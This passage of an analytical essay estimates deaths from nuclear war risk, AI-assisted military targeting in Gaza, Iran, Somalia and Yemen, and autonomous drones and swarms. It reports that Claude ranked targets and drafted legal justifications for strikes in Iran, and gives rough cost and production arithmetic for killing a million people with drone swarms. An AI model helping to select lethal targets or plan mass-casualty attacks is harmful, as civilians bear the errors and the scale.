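Forecasts also varied within each group. A quarter of the experts gave 1% or less, in line with the typical superforecaster. People with low forecasts stressed that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, that leaders fear retaliation, and that killing 10 million people would probably take an extensive exchange against major cities. People with high forecasts pointed to conflicts involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control. The two sides disagree about whether eight decades without nuclear war show that deterrence works or that the world has been lucky, much as Pinker and Clauset disagree about large wars in general.

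Williams and colleagues also asked experts which pair of adversaries would most likely be the cause if a catastrophe happened. Russia and NATO came first on average, but no pair dominated. Experts who did not specialise in a given pair gave median estimates of 20% for Russia and NATO, 20% for the Korean Peninsula, 15% for India and Pakistan, and 10% for China and the United States. Specialists on Korea put the peninsula higher, at 28%, and this was the only pair for which specialists differed significantly from the other experts.

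The experts' answers about particular events give a different impression from their ranking of adversaries. The median expert would triple the forecast of a catastrophe if Russia and the United States fought before 2030, and would multiply it by 2.3 if China invaded Taiwan. But the experts consider the invasion five times as likely, so it contributes more to the overall risk. Starting from a forecast of 5%, an invasion would raise the risk to 11.5%. With a 25% chance of an invasion, futures where it happens would account for 2.9 of the 5 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for futures where Russia and the United States fight. This calculation is rough, because it combines medians from different people and a catastrophe in such a future could have another cause. It still suggests that a funder who looked only at the ranking of adversaries would give Taiwan too little weight.

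Two of the six general policies that participants rated stood out. One was a secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, which the median expert thought would cut the risk by 25% and the median superforecaster by 15%. The other was for each of these states to carry out a "failsafe review", a search for ways in which false alarms, faults or human error could lead to a launch. The median expert thought these reviews would cut the risk by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 10%. For all six policies together, the median estimates were 50% among experts and 42% among superforecasters. Experts gave the network and the reviews each a 15% chance of being adopted soon, rising to 25% for the network and 30% for the reviews if a nonprofit had $500 million to spend on promoting adoption. Participants agreed less about ending the US president's sole authority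 to order a launch, which 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought would increase the risk.

It is hard to say how far to trust these forecasts. Most of the evidence that good forecasters beat chance comes from questions that resolve within six months, and this one runs for two decades. Few of the experts came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Earlier surveys are only a weak check. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, but if the estimate was right, that outcome had an 80% chance.

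### The death toll at which the two risks are equal

A 5% chance over 20 years is 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26% a year. This sounds negligible beside wars that kill people every day, but the comparison also depends on how many people a nuclear catastrophe would kill. If ordinary wars kill T people a year for n years, and a catastrophe has probability P over the same period, the expected deaths are equal when the catastrophe kills on average:

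D = nT / P

At the 2025 rate of 244,600 deaths a year, organized violence would kill about 4.9 million people in 20 years. A nuclear catastrophe with a 5% chance of happening in that time would account for more expected deaths if it would kill more than about 98 million people on average.

| Chance of a nuclear catastrophe over 20 years | Break-even toll at the 2025 rate | Break-even toll at the 1989–2025 average |
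|---|---|---|
| 10% (public) | 49 million | 23 million |
| 5% (experts) | 98 million | 46 million |
| 1% (superforecasters) | 490 million | 228 million |

The 10 million deaths in the survey's question is a minimum, so using it as the average understates the nuclear risk. A 5% chance of 10 million deaths would give only 500,000 expected deaths over 20 years. Assuming that every nuclear catastrophe would be an all-out war, however, overstates the risk. If indirect deaths doubled the toll of ordinary wars, every break-even figure would double too.

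An older survey gives some idea of the average death toll forecasters have in mind. Williams and colleagues report that 12 nuclear experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median probability of 3.4% that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. That is about 0.12% a year, or 2.4% over 20 years, roughly half of the 5% that experts gave in 2024 for 10 million deaths. If half of all nuclear catastrophes killed at least 800 million people, the average toll would be above 400 million, far past the break-even point of 98 million. But the 2022 panel was tiny, and the 2024 estimate came from a different group of experts.

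The superforecasters' answers are inconsistent. In 2022, their median estimate was a 1.8% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050. In 2024, a different group of superforecasters gave a 1% chance of 10 million deaths by 2045, though that should be considerably more likely, even with five fewer years. Perhaps the second group was more optimistic, or perhaps people can't reliably tell a 1% risk from a 2% one. Either way, the 1% estimate is too uncertain to show that nuclear war would cause fewer expected deaths than the wars people are already fighting.

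## Working out how many deaths AI targeting has added

Armed forces have used AI to find targets since at least 2017, which gives some basis for estimating m, the factor by which AI multiplies a death toll. The record is poor because governments rarely disclose which strikes relied on AI, and armed forces have tended to adopt the software at about the same time as looser rules on bombing. Four air campaigns offer useful evidence: Israel's in Gaza, and the United States' in Iran, Somalia and Yemen. As far as outsiders know, these campaigns mainly used AI in decision-support systems, so a human still approved the targets.

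### From data to an approved strike

The best-documented system is Maven, which grew out of a Pentagon programme called Project Maven. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, a study for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, recounts that Google was the first technology partner. It pulled out in 2018 after protests, and the data-analysis company Palantir stepped in. Shabibi's description and that in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) together give roughly this sequence:

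1. Drones, satellites, radar and intercepted communications supply images, video and signals.
2. Computer-vision models, trained on large amounts of earlier footage, mark objects such as vehicles.
3. The software combines these detections with other intelligence on one screen, where analysts can track an object or study the daily routine around it.
4. The software classifies and ranks possible targets, and recommends a weapon for each. In Iran, Anthropic's language model Claude did some of the ranking and drafted a legal justification for each strike.
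5. People check the proposal, and a commander approves or rejects it.
6. A crew or operator carries out the strike.

Formal approval comes at the fifth step, but people also shape the earlier steps by choosing the training footage, deciding what the software should treat as suspicious, and maintaining the databases of known sites. A mistake in any of this work can reach the commander in a finished recommendation. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, argues that a person who sees only the recommendation, can't inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising meaningful independent judgement.

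### Three ways AI can change a death toll

AI can lead to more strikes, to different errors in choosing targets, and to less checking by people. The number of strikes matters separately from how many people each one kills. If AI multiplies the number of strikes by s, and the deaths per strike by d, then:

m = s × d

Suppose AI makes each strike 20% less deadly but lets an air force carry out twice as many. The death toll is then 2 × 0.8, or 1.6, times what it would have been without AI, and the share of deaths attributable to AI is 0.6 / 1.6, or 38%. With twice as many strikes, deaths per strike would have to fall by half to keep the toll unchanged. Claims about precision concern only deaths per strike, so they could be true of every strike even if AI had made the war deadlier overall.

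Faster bombing doesn't always kill more people. If an air force has a fixed list of 1,000 sites, using software to bomb them in one day instead of ten might kill about as many people. AI adds deaths through s only when it leads to strikes that would not otherwise have happened.

A 2019 strike in the Syrian village of Barisha seems to have been one of these. US special forces were raiding the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, about 300 metres from a road. Shabibi reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A farm labourer named Barakat lost his right arm, and two friends who were driving him home died. If nobody would have noticed the vehicle without Maven, both deaths are attributable to AI, although a human ordered the attack. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the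 results of a second review.

Both the software's errors and the quality of human checking affect d. Military Times puts Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers managed 84%. Even perfect accuracy in identifying trucks would not show who is inside them. Suppose that 40 of every 100 proposed targets are wrong, and that reviewers approve all the correct ones. If they also catch nine in ten of the mistakes, 4 of the 64 approved targets are wrong, or 6%. If they are rushed and catch only half, 20 of 80 are wrong, or 25%. Worse checking therefore quadruples the error rate among approved targets, even though the software is the same. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, warns in Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* that operators may defer too readily to an algorithm's recommendations.

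Militaries and their suppliers argue that AI protects civilians by making strikes more precise. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to protecting civilians in war. In principle, fresher intelligence might reveal that a family has moved into a building, and quicker analysis might leave time to wait until they go out. But no armed force seems to have published a comparison of civilian deaths in similar strikes with and without AI, which would test the claim. Shabibi looked for signs of reduced harm in Somalia and found none.

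### Gaza

Israel used two systems in Gaza, Gospel to propose buildings and other structures as targets and Lavender to rate people by how likely they were to be militants. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They told him that in the early weeks of the war Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

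Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's armed forces, gave the best-known figures for the pace of target production in 2023. He said that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, that its new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war, and that the army attacked about half of those. The rise in proposed targets can't serve as s, because an army at war would have found far more than 50 targets a year without AI.

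Abraham's sources said the army checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender was right about 90% of the time. Officers could then approve a name with little further checking. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was male. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, though Israel did not necessarily attack them all. In 2024, Hudson notes, Human Rights Watch warned that Israel's digital tools relied on incomplete data and inexact estimates.

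Israel's armed forces denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. They called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Software helped compile information about people in both accounts, which differ on how much the officers relied on it.

Commanders' limits on civilian deaths may have mattered more than the error rate. Abraham's sources said the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike, whereas in earlier Gaza wars the limit had rarely reached ten.

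Suppose each strike kills its target and five bystanders, and one target in ten is the wrong person. Ten strikes then kill 51 civilians, of whom 45 are bystanders near real militants and six die in the mistaken strike. The widely quoted error rate would account for only those six, so lowering the number of bystander deaths that commanders accept would save far more people than removing every error from the target list.

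AI and the looser limits could also have multiplied each other's effects. If the new limits tripled the deaths per strike and AI doubled the number of strikes (again, invented figures), the toll would be six times as high. Removing AI would prevent half of those deaths, and restoring the old limits would prevent two-thirds. Nobody knows the real multipliers, because Israel would have bombed Gaza heavily after the 7 October attack even without Gospel and Lavender, and there was no comparable period of the war without them.

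### Iran

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in its 2026 war with Iran. According to Hudson, Reuters reported that the system supported almost all of about 13,500 US strikes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Military Times cites a Washington Post report that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time.

Maven supported nearly every strike, so there are hardly any strikes without it to compare them with. The United States had presumably kept files on Iran's bases for years, so it could have bombed many of the same sites without Maven, though more slowly. We don't know whether it would have found as many targets before the fighting stopped, so we don't know s either.

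The strike that drew most attention to Maven came on the first day, 28 February, when a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said it killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, although Iranian figures have ranged from 155 to more than 175. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval installation and had been inside the compound until a dividing wall went up between 2013 and 2016. It had a website and was active on social media.

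An initial US military inquiry found that US forces were likely responsible for the strike. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated intelligence from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which didn't show the school. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame for feeding old data into Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, also suspected bad coordinates rather than an AI malfunction, though he had no inside knowledge. The Pentagon has not disclosed what part AI played, and as of July 2026 it had released no final conclusion.

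The published evidence therefore points to outdated human data as the source of the mistake, but that doesn't settle how many deaths AI added. Without Maven, planners might have taken the same coordinates from the same old file, in which case AI added none. But if a slower process would have included a check of a recent satellite image, and Maven moved the site up the list too fast for anyone to make that check, AI added all of them. The missile seems to have landed where its operators aimed it, so its precision did not protect the children.

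Attributing this one strike to AI targeting would noticeably change any estimate for the start of the war. Futurism reports that at least 1,332 Iranian civilians had been killed by 6 March, and the strike's 168 deaths are about an eighth of that toll. Futurism attributes the toll to US attacks on more than 3,000 targets, but Israel was also bombing Iran that week. If Israeli strikes caused some of the deaths, dividing the toll by the number of US targets would overstate the deaths per target.

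### Somalia

Shabibi's study of Somalia comes closer to a test, because it compares strikes in the two years before Maven arrived with strikes in the two years after. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, the US military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny reproduces the study's figures, from which the ratios and the deaths per strike can be calculated.

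| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so more strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and more deaths per strike account for about 19. The rise in deaths per strike is uncertain because, with so few strikes, chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 about a quarter of the time.

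The Intercept's version of the study is headlined *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The headline is accurate about the order of events, but Shabibi also names other causes. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Donald Trump stopped requiring near certainty that strikes in parts of Somalia would not harm civilians. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

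Other evidence suggests that these changes mattered. General Thomas Waldhauser, then head of US Africa Command, said the looser rules let his forces pursue targets faster, according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. A source in the same article, who had also worked in Afghanistan, said strikes there normally had to meet five conditions, such as the absence of civilians. He said the conditions were weaker in Africa, and that he never worked out what they were in Somalia.

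The near-certainty rule apparently ended nine months before Maven arrived in December 2017, so looser rules already applied for more than a third of the "before" period. Comparing those nine months with the nine months after Maven arrived would hold the rules constant and better test Maven's effect, but it would include very few strikes.

The early software's poor performance is another reason for doubt. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. These figures are not specific to Somalia, where engineers had gathered the first training footage. But if the models did badly there too, they may have found few of the extra targets, and may also have produced false ones. Someone with access to the classified records of which strikes used Maven could distinguish these possibilities.

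The death counts are uncertain too. In 2019, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reported AFRICOM's claim that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians. On the same day, Amnesty International published evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes. Airwars' minimum is more credible than zero. But if outside groups investigated Somalia more closely after 2017, part of the increase in recorded deaths may come from better reporting.

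The same 79 deaths can therefore yield very different attributable shares.

| Assumption about Maven's effect | m | Attributable share | Deaths added, out of 79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It caused the whole rise in deaths | 3.2 | 68% | 54 |
| It caused all the extra strikes, but did not change deaths per strike | 2.4 | 58% | 46 |
| It caused half the extra strikes, but did not change deaths per strike | 1.4 | 29% | 23 |
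| It had no effect, and other changes caused the rise | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| It had no effect on the number of strikes, but each would have killed 10% more civilians without it | 0.91 | −10% | −8 |

The last row is possible even though deaths per strike rose, because looser rules could have added more deaths per strike than Maven prevented. Shabibi's finding of no evidence that AI reduced harm is fair, but it doesn't show that AI failed to reduce it.

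### Yemen, as a worked example

The United States has fought two recent air campaigns against the Houthis, the armed movement that holds much of northern Yemen. Operation Poseidon Archer, in which Britain was the main partner, lasted from January 2024 to January 2025. Operation Rough Rider lasted 53 days, from 15 March to 6 May 2025. A tempting comparison sets 21 civilian deaths in 931 strikes in the first campaign against at least 238 in 339 strikes in the second:

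2024: 21 / 931 = 0.023 civilian deaths per strike

2025: 238 / 339 = 0.70 civilian deaths per strike

This would be a 31-fold rise, but the calculation for 2024 combines two incompatible sources. The 931 comes from the Houthi leader, Abdul-Malik al-Houthi. Yemen Monitor's *Houthi Leader Claims 106 Killed, 314 Injured in US Airstrikes in 2024* reports that he also claimed 106 deaths, without saying how many were civilians. The 21 comes from the Yemen Data Project, a nonprofit that records air strikes and their victims.

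The project's own count of strikes is much lower than his. It treats everything that hits one location within about an hour as a single strike. By this definition, there were more strikes in 2025 (339) than in the whole of the earlier campaign. The 2024 rate of deaths per strike was therefore more than 21 / 339, or 0.062, and the rise was less than 0.70 / 0.062, or about 11-fold. Using one source for both deaths and strikes removes almost two-thirds of the apparent increase.

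Other organisations' counts for 2025 show how much the definition of a strike matters. Yeni Yemen's *International Report* gives figures from the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED), and Euronews' *حصيلة صادمة* (2025) gives Airwars' figures. Outlook India's *Pentagon Review Confirms 153 Civilian Deaths From US Campaign Against Yemen Houthis* covers the official US count.

| Who counted | Civilians killed in the 2025 campaign | Strikes | Deaths per strike |
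|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen Data Project | at least 238 | 339 | 0.70 |
| ACLED | 131 | 461 | 0.28 |
| Airwars | at least 224 | 33 | 6.8 |
| Pentagon | 153 | 3 | 51 |

The Pentagon counts only the three strikes that it accepts probably harmed civilians, and Airwars' 33 are presumably also a selection. Dividing a death toll by either count gives the average toll of a harmful strike, but does not measure how often strikes cause harm.

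The Pentagon's figures would also exaggerate the change between years. Dunya News' *US strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians, wounded 243 in 2025* (2026) reports that the Pentagon counted two civilian deaths from all US operations in 2024. The Yemen Data Project counted 21 for the Yemen campaign alone. The official toll for 2025 may still rise. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le Pentagone admet devant le Congrès 153 morts civils dans ses frappes* (2026) reports that officials compiled it without visiting the sites, and that Central Command was still reviewing 15 other incidents.

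Whichever count is right, AI can explain the rise only if its role changed between the campaigns. Maven was already in use in the region by February 2024, when, according to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, it helped choose targets for 85 US strikes in Iraq and Syria in one night. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that AI had also helped find rocket launchers in Yemen. No public record lists the strikes that Maven supported in 2025, but the same command was responsible for both campaigns, so Maven was probably used in both.

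If Maven had the same effect in each campaign, that effect cancels out of the comparison. Let d be its multiplier for deaths per strike, and let a and b be the rates without AI in 2024 and 2025. The ratio of the observed rates is then:

(b × d) / (a × d) = b / a

An 11-fold rise would be compatible with any value of d. For AI alone to cause it, d would have to be 11 times as large in 2025 as in 2024. Heavier use of Maven may have increased d somewhat, but the change in American aims is a much simpler explanation for most of the rise.

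ACLED (2024) described early strikes in the 2024 campaign as an attempt to destroy Houthi missiles and launchers while keeping civilian and combatant casualties low. UCDP's page on the conflict, *United Kingdom, United States of America*, describes the 2025 campaign as an explicit attempt to eliminate the Houthi leadership and organisation. People are more likely than missile launchers to be in cities and near families. *US Killed 25 Civilians in First Week of Renewed Bombing Campaign* reports the Yemen Data Project's finding that 55% of the first 38 strikes hit non-military targets.

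Two strikes caused almost two-thirds of the civilian deaths in 2025. One hit the fuel port at Ras Isa and killed 84 people, and the other hit a detention centre in Saada and killed 68, most of them African migrants. Without those two strikes, the rate would be 86 / 337, or 0.26, which is at most about four times the 2024 rate. Finding a fuel port does not require AI. If the strike on the detention centre was a mistake, software could have contributed to it, but no published evidence shows that it did.

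The faster pace of bombing didn't require AI either. The 2025 campaign averaged 6.4 strikes a day. The Saudi-led coalition's war in Yemen began in 2015, before Maven existed, and the Yemen Data Project recorded 25,054 coalition air raids over seven years, or nearly ten a day.

Longer-term data also link the increase to the new campaign. Middle East Eye (2025) reports that Airwars recorded at least 258 alleged civilian deaths from US action in Yemen between 2002 and March 2025, and at least 224 more in the next two months. If AI had been the main cause, some of the increase should have appeared in 2024, when US forces were already using AI.

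### The shares that the evidence allows

Somalia gives the only before-and-after range for the share of a campaign's civilian deaths attributable to AI, from slightly below zero to about 68%. Yemen doesn't narrow that range, because Maven probably served both campaigns, and Gaza and Iran have no suitable comparison. The evidence therefore allows a campaign's share to be anywhere in that range. Single strikes can fall outside it, as Barisha probably does.

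The lower half of the range seems more likely. In Somalia, Gaza and Yemen, political leaders or commanders loosened the rules or widened the aims of the bombing, and those changes would have raised the toll by themselves. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports on a study of 884 US and US-led air operations from 2007 to May 2025, which linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and how much harm commanders were allowed to accept. AI may still have had an effect, but a before-and-after comparison will usually attribute to AI some deaths that the rules caused.

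These shares cover only civilian deaths, whereas UCDP's totals for state-based conflict include fighters. Extra strikes kill both civilians and fighters. UCDP counts nearly 800 deaths in the 2025 Yemen campaign and says most were probably members of the Houthi movement. If AI made bombing more frequent but also more selective, it could account for a larger share of all deaths than of civilian deaths.

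Even at the top of the range, AI targeting has so far added far fewer than the one million deaths at which the comparison with a catastrophic war begins. Applying 68% to the 14,400 deaths that UCDP recorded in the war between Israel and Hamas in 2025 gives about 9,800, or 4% of that year's deaths from organized violence. Gaza's health ministry has recorded more than 70,000 deaths since October 2023, and even if AI targeting had caused all of them, the total would be under 100,000. So AI targeting may already have added tens of thousands of deaths.

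A few kinds of record would narrow the range considerably:

- **The use of AI in each strike.** A log would need to show whether software found the target, ranked it or only displayed it. Such a log may not exist even in secret. The military acknowledged that one of the February 2024 strikes probably killed a 20-year-old Iraqi student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, but said it could not tell whether AI had played a part in that particular strike.
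- **The history of each target.** The date on which a site first entered a target list, and who or what put it there, would show whether planners knew of it before the software proposed it. For Minab, this could settle much of the dispute.
- **The human review.** The time that reviewers spent on each proposal, and the proportion they rejected, would show how much checking took place.
- **Expected and actual civilian deaths.** Comparing the two would help to separate mistakes from harm that commanders had accepted in advance.

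Some of this information is becoming harder to get. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave harm should trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in similar missions, an independent review and a public explanation of the system's role. These steps would produce records of the worst strikes, but a sound estimate of m also needs data on ordinary ones. With both, researchers could compare strikes proposed by AI with other strikes on similar targets, carried out under the same rules and in the same weeks.

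## Judging whether AI-enabled weapons could kill millions

Targeting software has probably added tens of thousands of deaths at most. Weapons that steer themselves or choose their own targets could add far more, because they automate part of the attack as well as the search for targets. Drones are the best evidence, since armies already use them in enormous numbers and have begun to put AI in them.

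### How many people drones kill

In Ukraine, drones cause most military casualties. Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026 and attributed 32,739 of these casualties (71%) to drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Dagens' *Russian losses surge* (2026) reports that Latvia's foreign intelligence service attributes 70% to 80% of deaths and injuries on both sides to drones. Just Security's *drones are changing how wars harm civilians* attributes roughly 70% of Russian losses over the whole period since 2022 to drones, which looks too high because both armies had far fewer drones in the first years of the war.

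These shares combine the dead with the wounded. If the same 70% to 80% applies to deaths alone, it would account for 66,000 to 76,000 of the 94,700 deaths that UCDP recorded in the war in 2025. That would be more than a quarter of that year's deaths from organized violence.

Ukraine's own figures imply many more. Its defence ministry says drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026. Kyiv Independent's *Why more Russians are reportedly dying in Ukraine than ever before* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian official as saying that about 35% of Russian losses were deaths until 2025, and President Volodymyr Zelensky as putting the share at 62% in March 2026. Applying those percentages to the 302,000 gives 106,000 to 187,000 deaths from drones in ten months. Ukrainian units have to record each hit on video, but they earn points for hits, which they exchange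 for equipment, and this gives them a reason to claim as many as they can. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US research institute, independently estimated 275,000 to 325,000 Russian battlefield deaths from all weapons between February 2022 and December 2025. That averages 71,000 to 84,000 a year, which is lower than Ukraine's figures imply and close to UCDP's 77,700 for 2025.

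Among civilians in Ukraine, the share is smaller and harder to establish. UN monitors recorded 372 civilian deaths there in October 2026. According to *Кървав октомври 2026 г. 95% повече убити цивилни в Украйна* (2026), a Bulgarian news report on their findings, short-range drones killed 68 people and glide bombs killed 92. Long-range weapons killed 177, but the monitors counted missiles and long-range drones together, so drones of all kinds caused somewhere between 18% and 66% of the deaths. Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026) gives short-range drones a larger share than glide bombs, 19% against 18%, because its percentages include the wounded and glide bombs kill a larger proportion of the people they hit. For a longer but unspecified period, JURIST's *UN humanitarian chief warns increased drone use against civilians* (2026) attributes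 more than a quarter of civilian casualties to drones alone.

In Sudan, drones killed more than 1,630 of the 2,230 civilians (73%) whose deaths the UN human rights office verified between January and October 2026, according to allAfrica's *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes* (2026). The share was above 80% in the first four months, as UN News' *Armed drones leading cause of civilian death in Sudan war* (2026) reported, and fell to about 62% from July to October. The office expects the true toll to be considerably higher, and its figures exclude fighters. The period also included no massacre like the one in El Fasher, where the same office documented more than 6,000 killings, mostly with guns. A massacre of that size during those ten months would have made drones a minor cause of the verified civilian deaths.

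In *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) examined civilian harm in Gaza, Iran, Lebanon, Sudan, Ukraine and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They found that drones had become the largest cause of civilian deaths in several of these places, and that more than 100 states and dozens of armed groups now have them. They attribute the harm partly to faster strikes with less checking of targets, and say AI systems propose targets faster than people can validate them. They also blame heavy explosives in populated areas, sieges and deliberate attacks on civilians, none of which requires AI.

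### What onboard AI does

Counting every drone death as an AI death is probably the most common error in this debate. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that people were still remotely controlling most of the drones in Ukraine. Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the share under remote control since then, partly because wreckage rarely shows whether a pilot chose the target.

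Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes the usual arrangement, called last-mile autonomy. A pilot flies the drone, finds a target on the video feed and marks it. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone for the final seconds, even if jamming has cut the radio link. Both armies now do this routinely. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry tested systems that had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry said successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, but it gave no starting number, so the rise could have started from almost nothing.

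A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, claims that its guidance module raises a drone's hit rate two to five times. If that is true, and an army would otherwise have launched the same number of drones at the same targets, then m is between 2 and 5 for drones with the module, and between half and four fifths of their hits are attributable to AI. AI's share of all drone deaths would be much smaller. Suppose drones kill 70,000 people in a year and AI-guided drones cause a tenth of those deaths, a proportion invented for illustration. AI would then have added between 3,500 and 5,600 deaths. The number could be lower, since an army without the modules could send more drones or use ones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed.

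On 6 July 2026, Russian forces went beyond last-mile autonomy by launching about six small drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front, without marking a target. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Investigators examining the wreckage found a small Nvidia computer, sold to students and hobbyists from $249, that held terrain images for navigation and code specifying what the drone had been trained to attack. One drone's software probably chose the station's propane tanks. The drone missed them, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three of them.

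*Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) and *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) covered the strike, which The New York Times had investigated. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The foreword to the NRC report probably refers to this strike when it mentions a drone that apparently selected a target without human oversight, though it doesn't name the place.

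The evidence is much stronger than for the Kargu-2 in Libya, because investigators could read the drone's software. But a human chose the petrol station, and a piloted drone might have killed people there too. How much AI contributed to the three deaths depends on whether a piloted drone would have got through the jamming and whether its pilot would have missed.

### The case for calling swarms weapons of mass destruction

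Massacres like the one in El Fasher need many willing killers, and soldiers sometimes refuse to take part, desert, or testify later. A government with enough autonomous weapons would still need people to build, transport and launch them, but none of those people would have to face the victims. This is the main reason to think autonomous weapons could make mass killing easier, even if each one is no deadlier than a rifle.

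Campaigners popularized the idea with the "Slaughterbots" films of 2017 and 2021, in which tiny drones hunt people and kill them with small explosive charges. Maas and colleagues cite the physicist Anthony Aguirre's estimate of what such an attack might cost. He assumed that each drone would cost $100 and that half would kill someone. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones, costing $20 million, which he doubled to $40 million to allow for delivery. A US-made B61 nuclear bomb costs about $4.9 million, and estimates for a North Korean warhead run from $18 million to $53 million. A swarm would therefore not be especially cheap for its effect, but its makers would not need uranium or plutonium, which governments control closely. No export agreement covers the software for small autonomous drones or the chips that run it.

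Attackers would also need fewer pilots. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed what it said was one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, though no independent observer has verified the claim. At that ratio, controlling two million drones at once would take 10,000 soldiers instead of one per drone.

Zachary Kallenborn, a weapons analyst who supports the argument, thinks swarms could be as destructive as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but not the most powerful hydrogen bombs. The bombs dropped on the two cities killed at least 140,000 and 74,000 people. An attack of that size would be an atrocity on the scale of El Fasher or worse, but it would kill far fewer than a million people.

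### The drones needed for a million deaths

If each successful drone kills one person, and a drone succeeds with probability p, then the number of drones needed for D deaths is:

N = D / p

The table applies this to one million deaths, assuming production of five million drones a year, roughly the number of consumer drones sold worldwide in 2020. The costs include Aguirre's doubling for delivery. The last column uses a price of $1,000 per drone because The Fourth Law says its $150 module adds 10% to 20% to the cost of a drone, which implies a cost of $750 to $1,500.

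| Drones that kill someone | Drones needed | Time to make them at 5 million a year | Cost at $100 each | Cost at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 million | 5 months | $0.4 billion | $4 billion |
| 20% | 5 million | 1 year | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 10% | 10 million | 2 years | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| 5% | 20 million | 4 years | $4 billion | $40 billion |
| 1% | 100 million | 20 years | $20 billion | $200 billion |

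Ukraine gives some idea of which row is realistic. Suppose its forces used three million drones to inflict the 302,000 casualties they claim for the first ten months of 2026. Just Security reports that the government deploys "millions" a year, so three million is only a plausible guess. The range of deaths calculated above would then mean that 3.5% to 6.2% of the drones killed a soldier. At those rates, a million deaths would take 16 to 28 million drones, or three to six years of production at five million a year.

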